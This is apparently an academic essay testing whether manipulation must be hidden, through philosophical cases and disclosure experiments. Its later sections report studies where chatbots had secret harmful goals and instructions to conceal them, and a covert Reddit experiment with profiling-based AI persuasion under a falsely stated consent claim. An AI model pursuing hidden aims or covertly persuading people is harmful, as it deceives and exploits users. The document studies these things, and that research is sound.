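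Gorin's example of open temptation is nastier. Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion. Wilson is a recovering alcoholic, and Adams sets out to make her relapse. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes how good it feels to be drunk, and he does not hide his reasons. She gives in after a stressful event, starts missing work and loses the promotion.

Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville give an example set in the Second World War. American soldiers will fight only if it is common knowledge that none of them will defect, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Japanese propagandists promise to treat black defectors well. The black soldiers know this is a lie, and the Japanese know that they know. But the white soldiers may not realise that the black soldiers know. Even white soldiers who aren't racist may suspect that some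 of their comrades are racist. Trust collapses, and the army withdraws its black units.

Klenk's own example is Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who is about to turn 30 and doesn't plan to have children. She starts seeing more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

In his article on generative AI, Klenk adds two cases. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies, and the buyers know why. A company makes its subscription so tiresome to cancel that customers keep paying, though they can see what it is doing. Designers call this a roach motel.

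| Case | Intended outcome | Mechanism | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike's guilt trip | Open | Open, unless he exaggerates | Open |
| Adams's temptation | Open | Open | Open |
| Wartime propaganda | Open | Open, but soldiers misjudge each other | Open |
| Adverts for baby products | Open | Partly hidden | Open |
| Smell of cookies | Open | Partly hidden | Open |
| Subscription | Open | Open | Open |

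The adverts and the cookies are less open than they look, because a target who knows the method may still not recognise what it is doing to her at that moment. Zaire understands targeting in general, but she probably can't tell which of her doubts come from the adverts and which come from turning 30. A buyer who knows about the cookies may still mistake the comfort of the smell for a liking of the kitchen. Another problem with Zaire's case is that nothing in the story suggests the advertisers hope to make her want a child. They want to sell prams to people who need them, and if the adverts change her mind about having a child, they do so by accident.

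In the wartime case, the soldiers don't know what their comrades believe. If a white soldier could be sure that the black soldiers had seen through the promise, and that everybody else was sure of it too, the scheme would fail. A defender of the hidden-influence criterion might therefore say that the scheme worked by exploiting something hidden. But the Japanese didn't hide what the soldiers believed, which isn't a fact about the propaganda or one of the three facts that the readings pick out.

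The guilt trip may not be wholly open either. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, reports that Marcia Baron takes a middle position in this dispute, holding that a tiny amount of dishonesty can make a display of emotion manipulative. If Mike and his wife would be only a little uneasy, Mike gives Janice a false belief by saying they would be "sick with fear". The case is fully open only if they would be as frightened as he claims.

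### Coercion, bad reasons or something else

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply to cases like these that an influence you know about coerces you if you can't resist it and persuades you with bad reasons if you can. This reply works better for some of the six cases than for others.

The reply works quite well for Janice. Mike hasn't coerced her, since she could still go to New York and let her parents worry. Their fear is a real consideration, and if she decides it matters more than a holiday, he has persuaded her, perhaps with a poor reason. The reply works less well if she thinks her parents are being ridiculous and cancels because she can't stand feeling guilty for another week. Then she isn't acting on a reason she accepts, good or bad.

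It fails for Wilson. As with the martinis, not drinking remains an acceptable alternative, so Adams hasn't coerced her. He doesn't persuade her in any ordinary sense either, because she knows throughout that drinking would be a disaster. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would answer that a person who struggles with temptation and loses has still made the choice herself. That may be true, but it shows that Adams didn't manipulate her only if manipulating someone has to mean taking the choice away from her, and critics dispute that premise of their argument from authorship. It would also be odd to call what Adams did persuasion, since they write in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that persuading someone is "almost always acceptable".

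The commanders face neither a threat nor a bad argument. By the time they withdraw the black units, the distrust is real, and withdrawing the units is a sensible response to it. The Japanese have changed the facts the commanders must reason about, which is closer to sabotage than to acting on anyone's mind. The smell of cookies doesn't fit the dilemma either, because nobody treats the smell of baking as a reason to buy a house. The smell affects how the buyer feels about the reasons she already has.

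The defenders of hiddenness have the stronger argument about the subscription, though not because of their dilemma. They say that some of these designs openly inconvenience users instead of hiding anything, and that such designs are not manipulation. A customer who gives up after forty minutes on hold may have reasonably decided that her evening is worth more than this month's fee. The company has put an obstacle in her way, as it would if it charged a fee for leaving. When she signs up, however, the company usually hides how hard it will be to leave. If it manipulates her, it probably does so then.

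This leaves the cases of Adams and the version of Janice who thinks her guilt is undeserved. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also reply that in most apparent cases of open manipulation, the influencer is trying to hide his strategy and failing. That is plausible for a father who sighs and looks out of the window, but Adams isn't trying to hide anything.

Klenk also appeals to the philosopher Allen Wood, who wrote about advertising that manipulates people without deceiving them and found this "more appalling than reassuring". Klenk argues that if manipulation had to be hidden, Wood would have misunderstood the word. But an advert can avoid deceiving anyone and still hide how it works, so Wood's remark doesn't show that manipulation can be fully open.

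### What happens when the target sees through it

Klenk's other argument, about the car salesman whose buyer sees through him, starts from the claim that an influence would not have been manipulation if the target had uncovered it. He calls this the covertness counterfactual. If it holds, he argues, a target could stop the manipulation by noticing it, and so plausibly ought to. Her failure to notice would then be a moral failing, which is absurd. This argument doesn't depend on intuitions about guilt trips.

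The last step is weak, because being able to prevent someone from wronging you rarely obliges you to do so. You could prevent most burglaries of your house by fitting better locks, but you do nothing wrong by keeping the old ones.

The burden does shift to victims in another way, however, because Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum don't count an influence as hidden if the target could easily have become aware of it. Suppose the car buyer is tired and the flattery works without her ever noticing it, though she would have spotted it at once if she had stopped to think. By this definition the salesman hasn't manipulated her, so her carelessness excuses him.

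A defender can avoid much of this by defining manipulation as attempted hiding. The salesman tried to conceal what he was doing, so he manipulated the buyer, however alert she was. Klenk concedes that the counterfactual would then no longer hold. He objects that the new definition weakens the link between the growth of hidden influence online and the growth of manipulation, which is a fair point about systems whose workings are obscure though nobody tried to hide them. He mainly objects that some of the criterion's proponents explicitly reject the change, citing Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum.

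*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* doesn't support this claim. It says we might naturally apply the word "manipulative" to someone who often tempts people openly, meaning that he often attempts to manipulate. It describes manipulators as trying to hide something, and counts the manipulation as successful when they manage to hide it.

That is close to the other reply Klenk considers, which separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated. He is sympathetic to it but says defenders of the criterion can't use it, because their view is about manipulative behaviour. It is hard to see why they can't have one condition for acting manipulatively and another for being manipulated. Klenk's own account covers only manipulative acts, and he acknowledges that it doesn't explain what it is to be manipulated.

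So the argument from seeing through an influence shows that defenders of the criterion need to say whether it concerns what the influencer does or what happens to the target, but it doesn't refute the criterion. The two-part version, however, can't account for Adams, who neither tries nor manages to hide anything.

### A flaw in the reason offered

An influencer who is open about his aim, method and identity can still hide that the reason he offers is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1995 article by Claudia Mills, who wrote that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", while knowing they are bad. The hidden fact in this case is about the quality of the reason rather than about the influencer.

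It explains many guilt trips. Janice may know perfectly well that her father is making her feel guilty to keep her at home. But she doesn't see that his worry doesn't justify that much guilt about a holiday. Years later she might say that she always knew what he was doing but used to think he was right.

It also helps with the fully disclosed letter. Suppose the ambulances the letter describes were the only ones held up that year. The resident then knows everything about the sender but not how weak his evidence is. If ambulances get stuck every week, the letter gives her a good reason to worry, and it is much harder to say what is manipulative about it.

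But Mills's view has a problem, because it requires the manipulator to know that the reason is bad. Mike believes that Janice ought to feel extreme guilt, so on this view he isn't manipulating her. Noggle's 1996 theory that manipulators push people away from certain ideals has the same result, because the ideals that count are the influencer's own. Werner gives the extreme example of an egoist called Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon lies to people and plays on their emotions whenever it suits him, yet on Noggle's theory he never manipulates anyone.

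The philosopher Jason Hanna prefers to judge reasons by an objective standard, which would handle both Mike's case and Egon's. But it might also count anyone who sincerely repeats a bad argument as a manipulator. We could avoid this by requiring that the influencer know the argument is bad or not care whether it is, but then part of what makes the influence manipulative would be his attitude rather than what the target fails to see.

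Open temptation is a more basic difficulty. Wilson doesn't mistake a bad reason for a good one. Some people who relapse pour the drink while telling themselves it is a terrible idea. Others may convince themselves for a minute that one drink will be harmless, and in that minute the flaw is hidden from them. Adams would have done the same thing to Wilson in either case. The flaw isn't hidden from Janice either if she thinks her guilt is undeserved and gives in to it anyway.

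Noggle's more recent theory, from a 2025 book, does cover Wilson. According to his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure induces an akratic choice, meaning one against your own better judgement. Both therefore induce mistakes, but the mistake need not be hidden from the person making it, because people who act against their better judgement usually know that they are doing so.

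Pressure probably doesn't always work this way, and the encyclopedia itself says it remains to be seen whether the claim will convince people. In one of Klenk's examples, Taylor needs cheap housing in an expensive city and ends up in a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking but feels he has to join in to keep his place. If the cheap room is worth some unpleasant evenings to him, joining in is a reasonable choice rather than an akratic one. Noggle would then have to deny that the others are manipulating him, although many people would call it a textbook case of peer pressure.

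### Indifference to the target's reasons

Klenk proposes to look at why the influencer chose his method. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, states the account in two conditions:

- The influence is aimed at a particular effect on someone, or has the function of producing one.
- The aim of revealing reasons to that person does not explain the choice of method.

He used to call this careless influence, but people took him to mean that manipulators are lazy. Manipulators may plan meticulously, but they don't care whether their method helps the target see any reasons she has for doing what they want.

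We can apply the account by asking what the influencer would have done if his method had revealed no reasons. Klenk discusses a meditation app that sends its users messages about being mindful. If the designers would still have sent them to keep people using the app, the messages are manipulative. If they chose the messages because they show users why a pause might do them good, they aren't. Adams clearly fails this test, since he would have used anything that got Wilson drinking. So does the estate agent. The developer fails it too if he chose the ambulances because they would frighten the resident, and telling her so doesn't change why he chose them. Klenk (2023) uses the same account in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* to explain how being transparent about an algorithm can itself be manipulative, as when a company publishes an explanation of its algorithm only because explanations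 make customers more trusting.

Because the account can refer to functions instead of intentions, it also covers cases where no one intends to manipulate. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people watching, and nothing in it checks whether a viewer has any reason to watch the next video. Klenk also mentions software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically installs the one that sells most. The page's owner may end up with a manipulative design that he never intended or looked at closely.

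Mike's case is less clear. Klenk says that the account gives the right result for the guilt trip, but Mike may have chosen his words because he thinks that his wife's fear is a reason for Janice to stay at home. If so, he is mistaken about what her reasons are rather than indifferent to them.

The account's biggest problem is that it counts so many influences as manipulation. When a mother sings a silly song to get her two-year-old to brush his teeth, she isn't trying to show him the reasons for brushing them. Klenk accepts that parents like her manipulate their children, and replies that manipulation is often permissible. On that view she does nothing wrong, but hardly anyone would have thought she needed a defence. Harmless charm raises the same difficulty. A host who jokes with a shy guest to relax him isn't revealing reasons. The title of Barnhill's workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to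 Be Manipulated By This Paper*, doesn't reveal reasons either, and is presumably meant to make people smile and keep reading.

The example of dressing up for a job interview is especially awkward for Klenk, who uses it himself as a case of influence that isn't manipulation. A candidate who wears whatever will impress the interviewer seems to meet both of his conditions. Klenk could say that the suit reveals a reason, because it shows that the candidate takes the job seriously. That may be why some candidates wear one, but others would wear a tracksuit if that worked better, and they don't seem any more manipulative.

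Klenk's article on generative AI introduces manipulation as a morally dubious form of influence, and in that sense the silly song shouldn't count. He could avoid the problem by using "manipulation" as a morally neutral term, and his earlier article does say that manipulation isn't negative in itself. But then calling an influence manipulative would tell us little about whether to object to it. Klenk acknowledges that it remains a key challenge to avoid classifying AI systems as manipulative too broadly.

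Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, disputes the common view that manipulators always bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. Klenk agrees. His account counts a politician as manipulative if she argues for protecting the environment only to win votes, even if her arguments are excellent and voters can check them for themselves.

Dropping the requirement that manipulation be hidden also removes an easy way to tell it from coercion. Klenk accepts this and suggests that coercion may be a kind of manipulation, with force added. A robber with a gun would then be a manipulator, because he doesn't care whether he reveals any reasons as long as he gets the wallet. This view is consistent, but the hidden-influence criterion was attractive partly because it explained why the robber doesn't seem to be manipulating his victim.

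### Hiding as one feature among several

Shlomo Cohen gives up on finding one thing that all manipulators do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. How well that metaphor fits depends on several features. They include:

- intending to influence someone in this mechanical way;
- getting into the target's head;
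- exploiting psychological vulnerabilities;
- not being transparent;
- having effects that the target doesn't want;
- departing from what people would expect in the situation.

None of these is necessary. Most come in degrees, and so does manipulation.

This sorts the six cases fairly well. Adams's conduct has almost every feature except lack of transparency. He exploits an addiction, ruins Wilson's prospects, and does something nobody expects from a colleague. The estate agent's conduct has a few of the features weakly, since buyers expect sellers to make a house appealing and a pleasant smell does them little harm. The company with the tiresome subscription barely influences how its customers think. The candidate in a suit does what every interviewer expects.

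Cohen's view also explains why hiding an influence often seems to make it worse without being what makes it manipulation. The friends with the martinis are already treating someone as a thing to operate, and secretly paying a waiter would make that treatment more complete. It is more natural to say that the secrecy makes their influence more manipulative. A defender of the criterion has to say instead that the open version isn't manipulation and that secrecy turns it into manipulation.

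Cohen's category of manipulation, like Klenk's, is broad. It includes using non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities, and he regards much of this as a useful social lubricant. He concludes that manipulation isn't even typically bad and only seems so because we think of the extreme examples. This is easier to accept if the host who jokes with a shy guest is only slightly manipulative, rather than as much a manipulator as Adams.

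But the view is very hard to test. No single case could refute a list of features that are all optional, whereas one case of open manipulation refutes the claim that manipulation must be hidden. The list also gives the features no weights, so two people could agree that Mike was entirely open, that he played on his daughter's love for her parents, and that fathers often behave this way, and still disagree about whether he manipulated her. Cohen would say that there is sometimes no sharp answer, which may be true of Mike but is little help to someone who has to write a rule.

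## What experiments find when aim, mechanism or source is disclosed

Strudler's dependence condition requires that an influence work only because the target is unaware of how it works. Researchers can test whether an influence meets this condition by telling one randomly chosen group how it works, telling another group nothing, and comparing how much it affects each group. They can also test the effect of disclosing the influencer's aim or identity this way.

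Such experiments can measure how much of an influence's effect depends on keeping a particular fact from people, and so how well disclosure would protect them, but they can't settle what "manipulation" means. Suppose guilt trips turned out to work just as well on people who knew exactly what was going on. Klenk would take this to show how common open manipulation is. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could accept the same result but would say that these people had given in to pressure or acted on bad reasons.

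### Telling people about a default

Most of the trials disclose something about a default, the option that takes effect unless a person chooses another. *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, a 2016 working paper by Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, reports the most useful trial for comparing the outcome and mechanism readings. The researchers gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much they wanted to give to a fund that buys European carbon permits and retires them. Students kept whatever they didn't give. A control group typed in an amount. Everyone else saw a button for giving €8 and had to press a different button to enter another sum. Some of them also read that the default "might have an influence on your decision", that it was "meant to encourage higher contributions", or both.

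| What the students saw | Students | Average gift | Gave exactly €8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 45 | €1.67 | 0% |
| Default, with nothing disclosed | 46 | €3.24 | 20% |
| Default, with its possible influence disclosed | 43 | €2.49 | 7% |
| Default, with its purpose disclosed | 39 | €2.92 | 15% |
| Default, with both disclosed | 41 | €2.85 | 17% |

The default nearly doubled the average gift, and the disclosures made no statistically significant difference. The groups were small, though, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Students who read only about the default's influence gave 75 cents less on average than those who saw no disclosure. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, runs from €2 less to 50 cents more. Since the default had raised gifts by only €1.57, the trial can't rule out that this disclosure eliminated the whole effect.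 The published version, *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (2018), reports larger samples from Germany and the Netherlands and again finds no significant change, whether the disclosure covered the default's influence, its purpose or both.

These results bear more directly on the outcome reading than on the mechanism reading. Students who read about the purpose knew what the researchers wanted from them, and they still gave more than the control group. But students who read the sentence about influence learned only that the default might affect them. No students were told that defaults can work because people take them as recommendations, because people start from the suggested figure and adjust too little, or because changing the answer is a bother.

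Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, had already tested a longer disclosure. They asked Carnegie Mellon University alumni and *New York Times* readers to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments someone would want if she became too ill to say. (The paper gives the sample as both 758 and 1,027.) The form came with answers already ticked for five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. These defaults favoured comfort for half the participants and prolonging life for the other half. Some participants learned about the defaults before they started, and others only after they had finished. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

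Among people who did not yet know about the defaults, 46.9% of choices favoured comfort on the comfort form and 30.2% on the other form, a gap of 17 percentage points. Among people who knew in advance, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of just under 10 points. The default still had an effect after the warning, as Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise, but the effect seems to have shrunk by about two-fifths. Of the five treatments, only dialysis still showed a significant effect on its own.

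On the second form, people who had just learned that the first form had steered them could choose again from scratch, yet an 11-point gap remained between those who had started with the comfort form and those who had started with the other. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the default may have changed how people thought about the treatments. If so, disclosing an influence after it has affected people's thinking may come too late to undo it, even when changing their choice takes almost no effort.

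The researchers favored neither outcome, so their disclosure revealed no aim. It explained that another group was given the opposite answers already ticked, so participants had no reason to read the ticked boxes as a doctor's advice or to suspect the researchers of wanting one outcome. This makes the study a fairly clean test of whether people can set aside a default they know about, and participants could do so only in part.

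### Disclosures that persuade, and disclosures that nobody reads

In most later studies, disclosing a nudge changed people's choices little. Michaelsen's review *Transparency and nudging* (2024) found only one trial of a default with real stakes in which disclosure weakened the effect. In that trial, by Gråd and colleagues, the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when the default was disclosed. In some other trials, disclosure made a default more effective.

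*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that, on average, people complied more with nudges when researchers disclosed them. The difference was of medium size, but it was no longer significant in the studies that had also measured what people chose without any nudge. There were few such studies, so this check was weak. The evidence is also narrow, because defaults account for 88% of the results, a handful of research teams produced most of the studies, and all but two studies took place online or in a laboratory.

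One reason for caution is that a disclosure may itself persuade people. Telling students that a default is meant to encourage gifts for climate protection also reminds them that the gifts protect the climate. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues had predicted that this disclosure would raise contributions.

To find out whether a default still works once it is disclosed, a trial needs to compare default plus message with message alone. Most trials instead compare default plus message with default alone, which shows only whether adding the message changes behavior. Suppose that 40% of people donate when they see neither a default nor a message, 55% donate with a default, and 55% donate with a default and a message disclosing it. The default appears to work despite the disclosure, but if 55% would also donate after reading the message with no default, then the default has no effect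 once people know about it, and the message accounts for the whole increase.

Michaelsen describes one experiment that tested the disclosure message separately from the default. Paunov and colleagues took a message from an earlier study and found that, on its own, it changed behaviour slightly more than the default did. The two together had a larger effect than either, so in this case the message added to the default's effect rather than simply replacing it.

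A simpler worry is that many participants don't take in the disclosure. According to Michaelsen, in several studies only about half of participants or fewer could identify what the disclosure had said, even when choosing from a few options. Others notice the default without being told, as 71% of students did in one study. Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues found that about a third of people noticed a preselected option without a disclosure, and almost 60% noticed it with one.

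With a difference that small, a trial can miss a large effect. Suppose that a default has no effect on people who notice it. If a third of people notice without a disclosure and 60% notice with one, a default that moves choices by 15 points when undisclosed will still move them by 9 points when disclosed. A trial would need roughly a thousand people in each group to detect that drop reliably, and few of these trials are close to that size. So when disclosure leaves the average unchanged, it may be because knowing about the influence makes no difference, or because the disclosure made too few additional people aware of it.

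### Exposing a chatbot's aim and tactics

Conversations with AI models are a better test of hidden aims, because researchers can give a chatbot a goal that users would object to. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as money, loneliness or privacy. In some conversations the model had secret instructions to pursue a goal that was bad for the user, such as making her more dependent on it or pushing her towards risky investments. In others it had a good secret goal or none at all. Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

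The harmful goal roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief. All the participants knew they were talking to an AI system, so the model could influence them without hiding that it was an AI. The experiment shows that an influence with a hidden aim can work, but it doesn't show whether hiding the aim contributed to the effect, because nobody learned about the goal until the end.

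In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith and colleagues gave 488 Americans advice from a version of Google's Gemini that had a harmful hidden goal and instructions never to reveal it. After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on they saw labels on replies that used a manipulative tactic. They could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and the goal it might serve. These explanations were accurate because the software took them from the model's own plan for each reply.

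Without the disclosures, participants moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. With them, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78% and a standardised difference of 0.50, usually considered medium-sized. This is the clearest case in these experiments of an influence that depends on people's ignorance. The disclosures also came much closer to revealing a mechanism than the default trials did, because they showed people the tactic in the sentence where the chatbot was using it.

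The study doesn't show which information protected participants, because the same group learned about the aim and the tactics and was also warned that the chatbot might be manipulative. The warning alone may have put people on guard or made them reluctant to admit that they changed their minds. The study also didn't include an honest chatbot, so we don't know whether the remaining 3.3 points came from the manipulation or would have come from any friendly conversation about the topic.

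Two other findings suggest that the aim may matter more than the tactics, though neither is a direct test. Shen and colleagues used AI models to rate how manipulative or deceptive the wording of each conversation was, and most of these ratings barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. They also report that in a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues on financial and emotional decisions, assistants with a hidden objective were nearly as effective without explicit psychological strategies as with them. A trial that disclosed only the goal to one group and only the tactics to another would test this directly, as long as it described both in neutral words.

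Participants in the DISARM study who saw disclosures argued with the chatbot about its motives in fewer than one in twenty of their messages, and showed no resistance in 40% of them. Yet on average they were swayed much less than people who saw no disclosures. This fits Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's view that someone who knows about an influence can quietly discount it and carry on talking.

Disclosure mattered a lot here and little for defaults, probably in part because participants couldn't miss the notice, which interrupted the conversation and was followed by a short tutorial. But the chatbot also served an end that its users would reject, whereas most of the defaults served ends such as charity, health or the climate. A few of the exceptions in Michaelsen's review also suggest that the end matters. Steffel and colleagues found that disclosure reduced people's choices of luxury fittings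 for a hypothetical flat, but not their choices of environmentally friendly ones. Another pair of researchers found that disclosure weakened a nudge towards a riskier lottery.

The revised dependence condition would lead us to expect this, because it depends on whether the target would have guarded against the influence if she had understood it. People have little reason to guard against a default that serves an end they share. The trial by Gråd and colleagues fits less neatly, since its default favoured charity, though perhaps some participants simply preferred to keep their 50 cents.

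### Labelling a message as AI-written or sponsored

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI-generated content can be as effective in experiments as content written by people. This compares two kinds of author, so it doesn't show how readers' beliefs about who wrote a message change its effect. To test whether hiding the source matters, researchers have to keep the words the same and change the label that tells readers who wrote them.

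Gallegos and colleagues tested whether source labels change how persuasive a message is in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group read that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on how far views moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

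Inattention might explain some of the results on defaults, but it can't explain this one, because 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it. Readers accepted that a machine had written the message and found it about as convincing as before. This makes sense if they were judging the argument, which was the same whoever had written it.

The result also holds in conversation. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Boissin and colleagues had an AI model argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. Some thought they were talking to an AI tool and others to a human expert. The conversations made people less confident in these beliefs, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups.

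Both experiments are evidence against the idea that AI persuasion works because people mistake it for human persuasion. But they test only one meaning of "source", who or what drafted the words, and that meaning has the weakest case for including in a definition of manipulation. Neither tested what happens when people learn that a company with a stake in the outcome is behind the message, or that a group of supposed neighbours doesn't exist, so they don't show that readers of the bus-lane letter wouldn't care about the developer.

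*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (2020), by Eisend and colleagues, found that when people learn that someone has paid for an article or post, they recognise it as advertising more often and resist it more. They also think less of the brand, and find the content and whoever published it less credible. But a sponsorship label discloses the aim along with the source, so these studies can't show which of the two makes readers wary.

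### What it means when an influence survives disclosure

If people understand a disclosure and the influence still affects them just as much and in the same way, Strudler's condition is not met. The hidden fact may still have been important. Two shoppers might learn why a supermarket puts sweets beside the till. One is happy to be reminded of them and buys some, while the other is annoyed, tries to ignore them and buys some anyway. A trial that counts only purchases would record the same result for both.

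For the first shopper, nothing that mattered was hidden. For the second, the revised condition still applies to the undisclosed display, although knowing about it didn't help her. To tell the two shoppers apart, researchers have to ask people whether they minded the influence and tried to resist it. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues came close to this by asking the students, after they had decided, how far the default had pressured, manipulated or angered them. The ratings did not differ significantly between students who had read a disclosure and those who had not, which suggests that most of them were more like the first shopper.

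A disclosure can also leave the average unchanged if it makes some people resist and leads others to trust the influencer and go along. But the dependence condition applies to individuals, and it was met for those who resisted.

People's choices are also a poor guide to what they think of the influencer. In the studies that Michaelsen reviews, telling people about a nudge beforehand generally had little effect on the reputation of whoever was behind it. In two of them, people who found out only afterwards thought worse of that person or organisation. Their resentment resembles the feeling of having been played that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe, but it isn't evidence that they would have chosen differently, because they may just dislike not having been told beforehand.

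In the DISARM study, trust fell further than willingness to follow the advice. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the chatbot had good intentions was 5.02 without the disclosures and 3.51 with them, a standardised difference of 0.84. The standardised difference in people's intention to act on at least some of the advice was 0.52. Some people apparently stopped believing the adviser meant well but still thought parts of its advice were worth following, which can be reasonable, since a malicious adviser may say true things.

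An influence can survive disclosure and still be unacceptable. Adams's temptation of Wilson works even though Wilson knows everything about it, but her knowledge doesn't excuse Adams. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella and colleagues, 2025) gives a more ordinary example. If targeted messages keep their advantage after a warning, their power doesn't come entirely from secrecy. But a voter can still object that a campaign studied her personality and used what it learned to move her, and a warning doesn't answer that objection.

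## Whether undisclosed AI-generated persuasion is manipulative

Klenk points out that if hiding the source of an influence is enough to make it manipulative, then every undisclosed AI-written attempt to persuade is manipulative. The other positions don't imply this, and according to several of them, a message can be manipulative even if it is clearly labelled as AI-generated. Four cases show how the positions differ.

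A health charity uses an AI model to write an essay urging people over 65 to get a flu vaccine. The argument is sound, someone at the charity has checked every fact, and the charity publishes the essay on its website without mentioning the model. Now suppose it posts the same essay on a forum under the name of a retired nurse who doesn't exist.

In the other two cases, the use of AI is disclosed. In the first, a shopping assistant that introduces itself as an AI system recommends a travel insurance policy, but its owner doesn't disclose that the insurer pays for the recommendation. In the second, the charity emails a woman to ask her to get vaccinated, and the email names the charity and states that an AI model wrote it. Software predicted from her browsing history which wording would affect her most and picked a version about dying alone in hospital.

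In the table, "yes" means the case meets a position's condition for manipulation. The source reading appears twice because it can be taken to cover any undeclared origin or only a false impression of who is behind the message.

| Position | Unlabelled essay | Invented nurse | Sponsored assistant | Tailored email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reading | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mechanism reading | No | No | Only if its wording is slanted too | Yes, if she would have discounted it |
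| Source reading, any undeclared origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source reading, false impression of who stands behind it | No | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Reliable-assumptions test | Depends on what readers assume | Yes | Yes, if users expect impartial advice | Depends on what readers assume |
| Bad reasons disguised as good (Mills) | No | If her expertise sways readers | If the policy is a poor choice | If the fear exceeds the risk |
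| Induced mistakes (Noggle) | No | Yes | Yes | If the fear exceeds the risk |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several optional features (Cohen) | Hardly | To some degree | To a large degree | To a large degree |

On the broad source reading, the essay would no longer count as manipulative if one sentence named the model. But little was wrong with the essay even without that sentence, since readers can follow the argument and the charity will take responsibility for the facts.

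Adding "written with AI" under the nurse's name would help less, because readers would assume that a real nurse had used a model and was vouching for the result. The outcome and mechanism readings don't count this case as manipulation, since the charity is open about wanting people vaccinated and uses no hidden psychological technique. Their defenders can say that the charity only lied. But the nurse may persuade readers who would have ignored a charity, so a theory of manipulation that excludes this case seems incomplete.

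An AI label doesn't help the assistant's customer, who already knows she is talking to a machine. Knowing this may make her less wary, if she assumes that software has no financial interests. She needs to know about the payment. Hiding a goal doesn't always make an influence powerful, though. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that slipped arguments about universal basic income into people's conversations for eight weeks moved their views about a tenth as far as a single openly persuasive conversation did. The owner of an ineffective chatbot may still have tried to manipulate people.

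The email already has a label too, along with an honest account of who sent it and what the charity wants, but the woman doesn't know why it dwells on dying alone. Suppose the software had instead mentioned her newborn grandchild, whom she could infect. She would probably be glad of the reminder, because it gives her a reason she cares about. We can distinguish these two emails on the mechanism reading. We can't easily do so on Klenk's account, since the software picks whatever works in either case, so his account seems too harsh on the email about the grandchild.

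All the positions allow that a message can be manipulative even if it is labeled as AI-generated and every sentence in it is true. Only the broad source reading implies that the essay is manipulative simply because a machine wrote it. The verdicts on the nurse and the email depend much more on which position one accepts.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich combined several of these features in an experiment on real people. They posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million members. People post an opinion there that they accept may be flawed, ask others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The forum doesn't allow undisclosed AI-generated comments, and the researchers didn't tell its members, its moderators or Reddit what they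 were doing.

The researchers describe their procedure in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about recent events, and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation of the post's author, which another model had guessed from that person's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers used a model they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

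The system drafted 16 replies to each post. An AI judge chose between them in a knockout tournament, and one of the researchers' accounts posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiling prompt, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

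| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Written by people (baseline) | 3% | 2–3% |

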